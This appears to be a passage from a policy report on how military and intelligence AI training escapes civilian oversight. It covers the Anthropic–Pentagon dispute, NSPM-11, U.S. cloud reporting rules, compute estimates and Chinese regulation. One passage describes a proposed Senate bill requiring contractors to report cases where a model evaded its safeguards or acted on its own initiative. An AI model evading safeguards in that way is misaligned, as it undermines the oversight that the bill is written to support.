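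On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March and gave its own components 180 days to remove Claude.

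Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. The California case concerned a law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier to sabotage them. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process.

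The ruling established that once Anthropic supplies a model to the department or a main contractor for a military network, it cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. The model does not change by itself, and any update requires a new model, which cloud companies and the department test first. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The evidence and the concession badly weaken Michael's technical objections, but they do not answer the complaint that a supplier's terms can forbid something the law allows. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty such terms create for commanders.

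The other case, before the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The court ruled for the department by two votes to one on 25 September, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts applied different statutes, so neither ruling overturns the other, but they differ on how much proof of risk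 a judge should demand.

The Pentagon still designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. Michael confirmed this on 3 September, a week after the department lost in court in California (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later the department's technology chief said 90% of its classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers. The department expected to move the rest by October.

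On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

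The dispute concerned how the department could use a model, and neither side based its case on a training run. It still shows how little a company may be able to tell a civilian regulator. Anthropic knew what its contract prohibited but could not check whether the department complied. If Claude had caused a serious accident on a classified network, Anthropic might not have known there was anything to report.

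### The rule against vendor control in NSPM-11

In June 2026, with both lawsuits pending, President Trump addressed the concern about suppliers in a general policy, NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

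In the memorandum, the White House justifies the rule on the grounds that the supply of AI must not fail during a conflict. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the rule slightly more loosely, saying that a company may not disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval. This suggests that a company could disable a system with permission, whereas in the memorandum the approval requirement most naturally applies only to modifications.

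The rule concerns what a company can do, so a promise not to switch off a model is not enough if the company still could. A model that runs on the company's own servers would have difficulty meeting this standard, because the company can end the service. The simplest solution is to install a copy on machines that the company cannot reach. On the evidence in the California case, Claude Gov already worked that way, so the rule on control would not have prevented that dispute. It is less clear whether the clause also forbids restrictions on use. A contract term gives the agency a reason to stop but does not physically prevent it from continuing, and Hegseth's January order deals with such terms directly.

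Companies have a legitimate reason to want some control over the models they supply. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault may want to withdraw the model at once, and may have promised to do so in the safety framework it publishes under state law. If the model runs on a military network, the developer would have to ask the agency to withdraw it. The agency may have good reasons to refuse, for example during an operation, but no civilian regulator would take part in that decision.

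The rule also affects what regulators can learn about training. Once an agency has the weights on its own machines, it may be technically able to train the model further without the company knowing, though the contract may forbid this. The company's reports would then describe a model that the agency had since changed.

Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing information about threats. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become requirements in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

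Nguyen writes that lucrative contracts and security partnerships encourage companies to cooperate, and that termination is the penalty if they don't. The threat is weaker when a company has something the government badly wants. In spring 2026, after the ban on Anthropic's products, officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

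### The October 2026 Senate bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed that large AI contractors report to the Pentagon on their security. Vincent described their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, in October 2026. It would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions.

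These companies would have to disclose:

- their security policies and practices for their models;
- who has access to the weights and to training;
- suspected incidents, including theft or sabotage of data or models;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions on its own initiative.

They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour after finding that it was material. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

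Banks told Vincent that adversaries are trying to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needs to see insider threats. Gillibrand is concerned that the department is deploying very powerful AI without sensible safeguards. The bill fits both concerns, because a company that knows who can access its weights can more easily prevent theft and notice when a model does something it should not.

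The $100 million condition would probably cover the four companies with 2025 awards if it applies to the $200 million ceiling, but perhaps not if it applies only to money spent. A smaller contract can still pay for a large training run. At the assumed rental price, $50 million buys about 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold. A specialist contractor that trained one secret model for that sum could fall outside the bill.

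The Senate bill would send the reports to the Defense Department, which is also the customer. Civilian regulators would not receive them directly, whereas the FRONTIER Act would send reports on confidential deployments to the Commerce Department. Because the Senate bill regulates contractors, it also would not require the Defense Department to report models that its own staff train.

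## Classified cloud regions and customer-identification rules

An agency that wants to train a model on secret data needs thousands of chips on a closed network. It can buy the chips or rent them from a cloud company. Cloud companies group neighbouring data centres into "regions" that they run as single units. A classified cloud region is one that a company builds and runs only for secret government work.

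A classified cloud region uses much the same hardware and software as a commercial one, but the provider puts the machines in guarded buildings, hires staff with security clearances, and connects the region only to the government's classified networks. Engineers call this separation from the public internet an air gap. Anything that crosses it, including software updates, training data and model weights, goes through controlled transfer points.

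Amazon opened the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work in 2014, at the Top Secret level, and a Secret region in 2017. It has since added a second region at each level. Its GovCloud regions, which date from 2011, hold sensitive but unclassified work. All of these regions are physically and logically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also run classified clouds. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave the four companies a shared contract, worth up to $9 billion, for cloud services at every classification level.

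### The Pentagon's impact levels

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level", which reflects how much damage a leak or failure would do. The levels in use are 2, 4, 5 and 6. Top Secret work is outside the scale and follows the intelligence agencies' own accreditation rules.

| Level | Information | Amazon regions that can hold it | Cut off from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Commercial regions, GovCloud | No |
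| 4 | Controlled but unclassified, such as personnel or export-controlled data | GovCloud | No, but Pentagon traffic passes through a guarded gateway |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, and unclassified national security systems | GovCloud | As for level 4 |
| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Secret regions | Yes |
| None | Top Secret | Top Secret regions | Yes |

A system can be exempt from the White House's civilian AI rules without running in a classified region. For example, an unclassified military command system in a Level 5 region, which is not classified, can be a national security system under US law, and the rules do not apply to those systems.

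### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's proposed customer-identification rule was the most detailed American attempt to make cloud companies report training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, published it in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have applied to American companies that rent out basic computing on which customers install their own software. Commerce estimated that it would affect at least 25 providers, and up to 1,837 if every telecoms reseller turned out to sell such services.

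Each provider would have had to find out whether a prospective customer and its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". Beneficial owners are individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were U.S. persons, the account would have been exempt. Otherwise, the provider would have had to verify identities before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. It would also have had to impose the same procedures on foreign resellers and certify its programme to Commerce every year.

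The duty to report training was separate. A provider had 15 days to tell Commerce once it knew of a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by declining to look. The report would have covered:

- who the customer was and how it paid;
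- the estimated number of operations, with start and end dates;
- the type of chip;
- how the customer protected the weights, and any serious breach in the past four years.

The proposed text set no FLOP threshold. Commerce intended to publish the technical conditions later and update them as technology changed. Until then, President Biden's 2023 order set a default of 10^26 FLOP on a very large cluster.

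Commerce also anticipated less obvious arrangements. An American company that invested in a foreign one by giving it computing credits would have had to report if it had reason to believe the credits would be used to train such a model. An American company that trained a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building would also have had to report, but the building's owner would not.

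A provider with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The secretary of commerce would have ruled on the application after consulting the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, among others. No provider could get an exemption from the training reports.

### Status of the proposal and the 2026 export rule

Commerce never finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025, and neither a final version nor a withdrawal appears to be public as of December 2026. The rule's training reports relied on Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Commerce could still revive the identity checks, because they relied on an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term.

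CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, had advised Commerce to proceed only with customer identification for now, partly because judging whether a model had dangerous "potential capabilities" was harder. That judgment is difficult because a cloud company may know little more than that its chips are in use.

The November 2026 export rule addresses some of the same activity through controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent significant computing to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, including China, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which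 is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. In 90 days, they could perform about 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold. Chips in linked data centres count together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among those sites.

This is a licensing rule for exports, and Commerce would learn nothing from it about an American agency's AI training. It concerns data centres overseas, so it also does not replace the 2024 proposal in the case of a foreign company that rents chips in Virginia.

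### Whether classified regions are a blind spot

If the 2024 proposal had become law and the US Army had rented 32,000 chips for 90 days, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the cloud company would have reported nothing to Commerce, whether the chips were in a classified region or an ordinary commercial one. The reporting rule would not have applied in either case because the Army is not a foreign person.

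The Army's account falls outside the rules on either reading of the definitions, which cover individuals and entities, with "entity" including organisations in general. If the Army is an entity, it is an American one and its account is exempt; if it is not, it cannot be a "customer" or a "foreign person". The gap came from the decision to regulate only foreign customers, and moving the work into a classified region would not have widened it.

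A contractor would usually have been exempt for the same reason, unless it had a foreign individual among its beneficial owners. Such owners make it harder for a company to get a security clearance, so this exception would rarely have mattered for classified work.

The proposal could have exposed American allies' training runs to the Commerce Department. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in 2025 for a sovereign cloud, which keeps the ministry's data under British control. A British ministry is a foreign person under the proposed definitions, which make no exception for friendly governments. If the ministry had trained a large enough model on such a service, Google might have had to report it to Commerce. That would have depended on which Google company signed the contract, since Commerce did not count an American provider's foreign subsidiaries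 as American providers. No published British rule would have required anyone to report the training to a British regulator.

Classified cloud regions hide how an agency uses its machines, but do much less to hide the machines, which the cloud provider may want to announce to investors. An outsider can therefore estimate how much an agency could train, but cannot tell whether it has trained anything.

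### What a rule for every customer would meet

Classified regions would become a gap in oversight if Congress or Commerce extended reporting to domestic customers. The first obstacle to doing so is legal authority. Commerce based the 2024 proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, so it is a poor basis for monitoring American customers. The Defense Production Act, which Commerce used for its surveys of AI developers, would fit better, and a new statute would be safer than either.

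Secrecy law allows disclosure of a classified project to people who have a clearance and a need to know, though a cloud employee who described one to an uncleared official could go to prison. Commerce already employs cleared staff, who use intelligence when they decide on export licences. Need to know is harder to establish, because the agency that holds the information normally judges it. An intelligence agency could decide that Commerce did not need to know about a training run, and only the White House could settle the dispute.

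Under the 2024 proposal, a violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. If a cloud company faced similar penalties for not reporting an agency's training run, it would also risk losing its contract and clearance, and being prosecuted, if it did report the run. Companies would be unlikely to accept this without a written rule on which duty came first, and the drafters would probably put secrecy first.

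Checking identity would also serve no purpose, since the provider knows that its customer is the government. A regulator would want information about activity. Steptoe observed that the 2024 proposal already went beyond identity, because its provisions on malicious activity implied ongoing monitoring of what customers did. An agency would not allow that on a secret network. The least intrusive alternative might be a classified count of chip-hours, which the provider needs anyway for billing. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. Heavy everyday use of a finished model could produce the same count, so a regulator could only treat it as a reason to ask questions.

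Commerce would also be questioning agencies that answer to the same president. BIS said when it released the November 2026 rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A department that issues rules drafted by the president's security staff is not well placed to police the agencies those staff coordinate.

### Whether a large run would fit

A rule for cloud companies would not cover computers the government owns, such as El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for AI work. The Energy Department built it to simulate nuclear weapons and moved it to a classified network in 2025. Under the assumptions used earlier for chips per run, with chips averaging 40% of their top speed, the whole machine could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in under a week and one of 10^26 FLOP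 in about 65 days.

The table shows the same calculation for other public machines, counting each of the newer Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne as 2.5 H100s. The calculation assumes that one run uses the whole machine.

| Machine | Status | Classified | Chips | Days for 10^25 FLOP | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | Built | Yes | 44,500 | 6.5 | 65 |
| Equinox, Argonne, near Chicago | Announced in 2025, due in 2026 | No | 10,000 | 12 | 116 |
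| Solstice, Argonne | Announced in 2025 | No | 100,000 | 1 | 12 |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | Built | No | 24,000 | 12 | 120 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol, England | Built | No | 5,400 | 53 | 530 |

These figures are optimistic because El Capitan's engineers designed it for physics simulations, and training a language model on it might not reach 40% utilization. At 20%, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than four months. The nuclear weapons laboratories would also have to give up their main computer for that time, which they would resist. A run of 10^25 FLOP is much more plausible, because a large scientific project might get a week or two of machine time. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model with either amount of compute on El Capitan.

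Europe's civilian machines include Isambard-AI, which could reach the EU's threshold in under two months but would need a year and a half to reach the American one. France's armed forces ministry opened a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, near Paris in 2025. Asgard would need about 3,200 chips as fast as an H100 to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days.

The planned American capacity is far larger. In November 2025 Amazon committed up to $50 billion to AI and supercomputing for government customers, with construction starting in 2026. The plan adds nearly 1.3 gigawatts across the Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions and includes Amazon's tools for training and customising models as well as running them. Amazon gave neither the number of chips nor the split between regions, so the electricity supply is the best guide to computing capacity.

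An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. The 32,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would draw about 45 megawatts, or 3.5% of the planned total. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period would draw a tenth as much. Even if only a tenth of the new capacity went to the Top Secret regions, nearly three of the larger runs would fit there at once. This estimate assumes that Amazon puts enough chips in one place and that agencies are not already using them for other work. The planned total is also a maximum, so Amazon could build less.

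More classified computing capacity may follow. The Energy Department has announced another classified supercomputer, Mission, for the Los Alamos laboratory. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gave his science adviser and the budget director until 3 September 2026 to draw up a roadmap for the computing needs of the defence and intelligence agencies. The roadmap was to include a test range and high-security AI facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The memorandum sets no target in chips or megawatts, does not require the roadmap to be published, and makes the facilities subject to funding from Congress. It also orders shared exchanges for data and models that agencies can reach from several closed networks. With these exchanges, one agency could train a model on whichever classified machine had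 spare capacity, and the others could use it without a copy leaving classified systems.

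## State and military AI computing in China

China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so a ministry or military unit that trains a model for its own use has no obligations to the civilian regulator under them. No published Chinese rule appears to require advance notice of a training run because of its size. Outsiders know about Chinese military AI mainly from purchase notices, research papers and patents. These show that the military adapts civilian models, but not whether it also trains large models of its own.

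### What the civilian rules cover

China regulates AI through ministry measures, national standards and sector rules, and has no single AI act like the EU's. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and to new sector rules. The main regulation on AI models is the Interim Measures for generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the measures in July 2023 with six other central government bodies, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

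Article 2 applies the Measures to services that use generative AI to produce content, such as text or video, for the public in mainland China, according to the translation in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A further paragraph excludes companies, research institutes and professional bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the article as excluding research and internal applications. The exclusion is based on activity rather than defence, so it covers an army's internal model on the same grounds as a bank's.

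Public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through one or more of three procedures. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau, explains the procedures, and the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions lists the documents they require.

| Procedure | Who files | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation algorithms and similar services | Provider's name, form of service, field of use, type of algorithm, self-assessment |
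| Model filing | Providers of a public service built on a model they developed or redeveloped | Application form, security self-assessment, list of blocked keywords, test questions, rules for labelling training data |
| Registration | Providers whose public service calls an already filed model | A simplified set of documents |

A 2022 rule, quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, requires an algorithm filing within 10 working days of the start of the service. ChinaTalk found the procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing, so any list of documents may be out of date. The Carnegie Endowment concluded from the algorithm registry's user manual that companies must list their data sets but do not have to give the government access to their code.

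The national standard on the security of generative AI services, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has chapters on training data, model security and safety measures, but none on the amount of computation. An earlier version, translated by CSET, included a supply-chain assessment of a model's hardware, which covered where the chips came from but not how many FLOP a developer used.

Chinese filing consultants, however, say the application form for model filing has a field for the computing resources used in training. If officials require providers to complete it, the CAC has rough compute figures for public chatbots. It would get them only when a provider was preparing to launch, and never for a model kept inside an organisation.

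Separate civilian measures on ethics review, issued in 2023 by the science ministry and nine other departments, do cover development. They require expert review of research on algorithms able to mobilise public opinion. Because the review concerns ethics, the measures set no compute threshold either. Some institutions collect more information for their own purposes. Peking University's internal registration form, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), covers projects still in development and includes a question on whether they involve pre-training a foundation model. A university office may therefore learn of a training run before any national regulator does.

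### Military data

Under Article 54 of China's 2021 Data Security Law, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, the Central Military Commission is to formulate separate measures for military data "in accordance with this Law". Article 53 applies the state secrets law to any processing of data that involves state secrets.

The EU's AI Act excludes defence systems and leaves each government to decide whether to regulate them. China's Data Security Law assigns the regulation of military data to the Central Military Commission, which also commands the forces being regulated. Because the law does not define military data, a company that trains a model on records supplied by the navy could find that the commission's rules apply to those records, while civilian rules still cover its ordinary customer data. The Cybersecurity Law similarly leaves the protection of military networks to the commission.

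None of this is a rule on training runs. The commission does not publish most of its regulations, so it may have issued one internally.

### The draft export thresholds

In October 2026 China proposed its first compute threshold for AI models, as part of its export controls. 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce, published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. It proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI, and took comments until 15 November.

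*跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that was developed with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The compute threshold matches the one in the American state laws. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the limit on weights, but the draft exempts technology already public through open release, including the open versions of the first two.

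The draft would also ban some exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives as examples AI agents that serve national defence and core government work, and models trained on the most sensitive national data. The licensing rules would also cover computing clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator chips, so a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a Gulf state the complete plans for one.

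Exporters already have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. They must tell the ministry about the two parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The required information does not include training compute, although an exporter would have to know how much was used to tell whether the technology was covered. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the purpose was to learn about demand for exports and prevent risk.

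None of this applies to a military model that never leaves China. However, the threshold shows that Chinese officials accept FLOP as a workable legal measure, so a domestic reporting rule would not need a new one.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Earlier leaders had pushed defence factories to make civilian goods, and Hu Jintao spoke of fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Communist Party created a Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, chaired by Xi, to make ministries, provinces and the armed forces cooperate. The phrase has since become rare in top-level documents, which refer instead to integrated national strategic capabilities. The change followed heavy American criticism, and few analysts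 think Beijing gave up the aim.

The policy works through several channels. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department publishes some of its needs online, where private firms can bid to meet them. A civilian agency, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, licenses firms to do weapons work. Seven universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, belong to the industry ministry. Many other universities host defence laboratories.

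The National University of Defense Technology, which the armed forces run, designed the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which was installed at a national centre in Guangzhou that serves civilian scientists. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to both the university and the centre, citing work on nuclear explosions.

Analysts disagree about how well military-civil fusion works. The US State Department argued in 2020 that the Chinese Communist Party was systematically removing the barriers between civilian and military research, and American officials often add that Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence work. If they are right, a large computing cluster at a private firm is in effect a military asset. Kania and Laskai, in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), replied that American officials were treating a goal as an accomplished fact.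 They argued that entrenched state defence conglomerates, secrecy rules and slow procurement kept private firms out, and they took the need for a commission chaired by the head of state as a sign that the strategy had been meeting resistance.

Later procurement data supports a position between them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET, examined about 2,900 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, about three quarters were firms or institutes outside the traditional defence sector, though state-owned groups were still among the largest winners. The data shows that private companies can now sell to the army, but it doesn't cover whether any have gone further than selling software and handed over a training cluster for three months.

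### What purchase notices and papers show

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), an earlier CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among some 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. The contracts covered uses such as autonomous vehicles, surveillance image analysis and machinery maintenance. The study estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Its data predate the boom in large language models, so it does not show current spending on them.

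Recent Chinese military procurement notices name commercial AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which reviewed procurement records. In October 2024 the military asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that would support development work with Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet access. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a place to practise on computer systems, and asked for help with "intelligent attack".

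A purchase notice is evidence of what a unit wanted when it published the notice. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. From these visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a channel of contact, but they did not describe the conversations. Both committee chairmen want wider restrictions on Chinese models. That is a reason to give the notices, which others can check, more weight than the inference from the visits.

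Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents, along with research from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. The researchers used distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger one's answers. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that the small model can then run locally, without the computing resources needed to build a leading model.

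In 2024, researchers with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that they had trained further on 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue had about 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would have taken 6 x 1.3 x 10^10 x 10^8, or about 8 x 10^18 FLOP. A single H100 could do that in under six hours. Civilian compute thresholds are about a million times higher than this FLOP estimate, or more.

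These sources agree on a pattern like the American one, in which the armed forces adapt finished models. They cannot establish whether the PLA also trains large models from scratch, because the military would not advertise a secret project on a public procurement site and its scientists need permission to publish. Papers can also exaggerate, since authors want funding and promotion. Open-weight Chinese models are free and close to the best available, so the PLA has a strong reason to adapt them instead of using months of scarce computing to train its own. That makes a very large military training run from scratch less likely, though training on secret signals data would still offer something no public model has.

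### How much computing the state owns

China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 x 10^18 FLOP per second in mid-2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. That is roughly the nominal speed of 788,000 H100s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days would need about 32,000 H100s, or 4% of that capacity.

The ministry's figure covers private and public owners together, and no official breakdown shows how much the state controls. State-owned telecoms companies hold a large amount. China Mobile alone reported about 61 x 10^18 FLOP per second in mid-2025, including capacity that it rents. On paper, that could finish the same run in about 47 days, but the machines are of several types, spread across many places, and used by customers. China Telecom, another state-owned operator, announced in 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion weights on Chinese-made chips.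 This counts as a state training programme only if the company trained the model for the government's own purposes, and not as a commercial product for its customers.

Independent estimates rely on incomplete data. In 2025 Epoch AI published a data set of about 500 AI supercomputers, in which China had about 15% of the combined performance and the United States about 75%. The researchers thought it covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. Chinese owners have become more reluctant to publicise their machines since American export controls tightened, so the Chinese share may be too low. Military clusters would be especially likely to be missing.

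Local governments also learn about civilian computing by subsidising it. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission subsidises companies that rent computing to develop large models, and they can apply directly or have their computing provider apply through the city's computing-scheduling platform (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). To join the city's list of recommended providers the previous year, a provider had to use data centres connected to a municipal system that monitors energy efficiency (上海市经济信息化委, 2025). Because officials pay for some computing, they receive information about it that no reporting rule requires. Military units do not need these subsidies, so officials would not learn about their computing this way.

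### The national computing network

In February 2022 the government approved the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, which designated eight regions as national computing hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Four of the hubs are in or near the rich coastal and inland cities that generate most demand, and four are in Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, where land is cheap and electricity plentiful. A follow-up policy in December 2023 set goals for the end of 2025. New data centres in the hubs were to get more than 80% of their power from renewable sources, and data was to travel between hubs in demonstration areas within 20 milliseconds.

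The network mostly schedules jobs. For example, a company in Shanghai sends a whole job to Ningxia because chips are idle there, and the job runs entirely at that site. In distributed training, by contrast, several sites work on the same job and must exchange data constantly, or at least regularly, throughout the run. A scheduling platform could help arrange such a run, but its existence is not evidence that one has taken place.

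There are few reports of actual distributed training. In September 2024 the American analyst Patrick Moorhead wrote that a Chinese company had trained one model across several data centres using different types of chip. He had learned this in a confidential conversation and named neither the company nor the model. In December 2025 Chinese state media described a national test network linking 40 cities. Its director, Liu Yunjie, said that computing centres up to 2,000 kilometres apart could work together at 98% of the efficiency of one site. That figure is hard to interpret without the model size, number of chips and length of the run, and it might come from a short demonstration.

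The October draft export list includes fault-tolerance technology for "distributed training", according to 荣. Engineers in China and elsewhere usually use that phrase for training on many chips in one building. The draft lists this technology among the controls on large clusters, next to high-speed links and the mixing of chip types, so its inclusion does not establish that anyone is training across cities.

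Official plans cite electricity as the main motive for the network, along with balanced regional development. A shortage of good chips is the likelier motive for combining sites and chip types in one training run. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attributes China's weaker chips to its weakness in chipmaking equipment, and finds that Chinese developers therefore depend on foreign cloud computing. It also reports that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced AI chips. A firm that has bought small lots of Nvidia chips over several years, and filled the gaps with Huawei chips, may own enough computing power for a large run but not enough chips of one type at one site. The PLA has fewer options because it would be unlikely to send secret data to a foreign cloud, such as one in Malaysia.

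None of the public reports lists hiding from a Chinese regulator as a reason to split a training run across sites. The regulator has no rule that a single large site would trigger.

### Oversight in a party-state

In Europe or the United States, a national security exemption keeps information from an authority that might object. In China, the civilian regulator, the CAC, answers to the same leadership as the armed forces. The CAC is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace, and Xi chairs both that commission and the Central Military Commission. He also heads the central national security leadership, which decides on data security work under Article 5 of the Data Security Law (Lexis China, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*). The recently amended Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, places all cybersecurity work under the party's leadership.

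A military exemption in Chinese law does not stop the top leadership from learning about a training run. Xi could order the Central Military Commission to list every model the PLA had trained, but the list might be inaccurate because officers have reasons to hide failures and waste from their superiors.

The exemption keeps military AI training outside the ministries' oversight. According to China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*, the State Council, China's cabinet, runs economic mobilisation and shares responsibility for conscription and border defence with the Central Military Commission, which alone commands the armed forces. The science ministry therefore has no authority to ask the PLA what AI models it is training, and a minister who thought a military model dangerous would have to raise it through the party.

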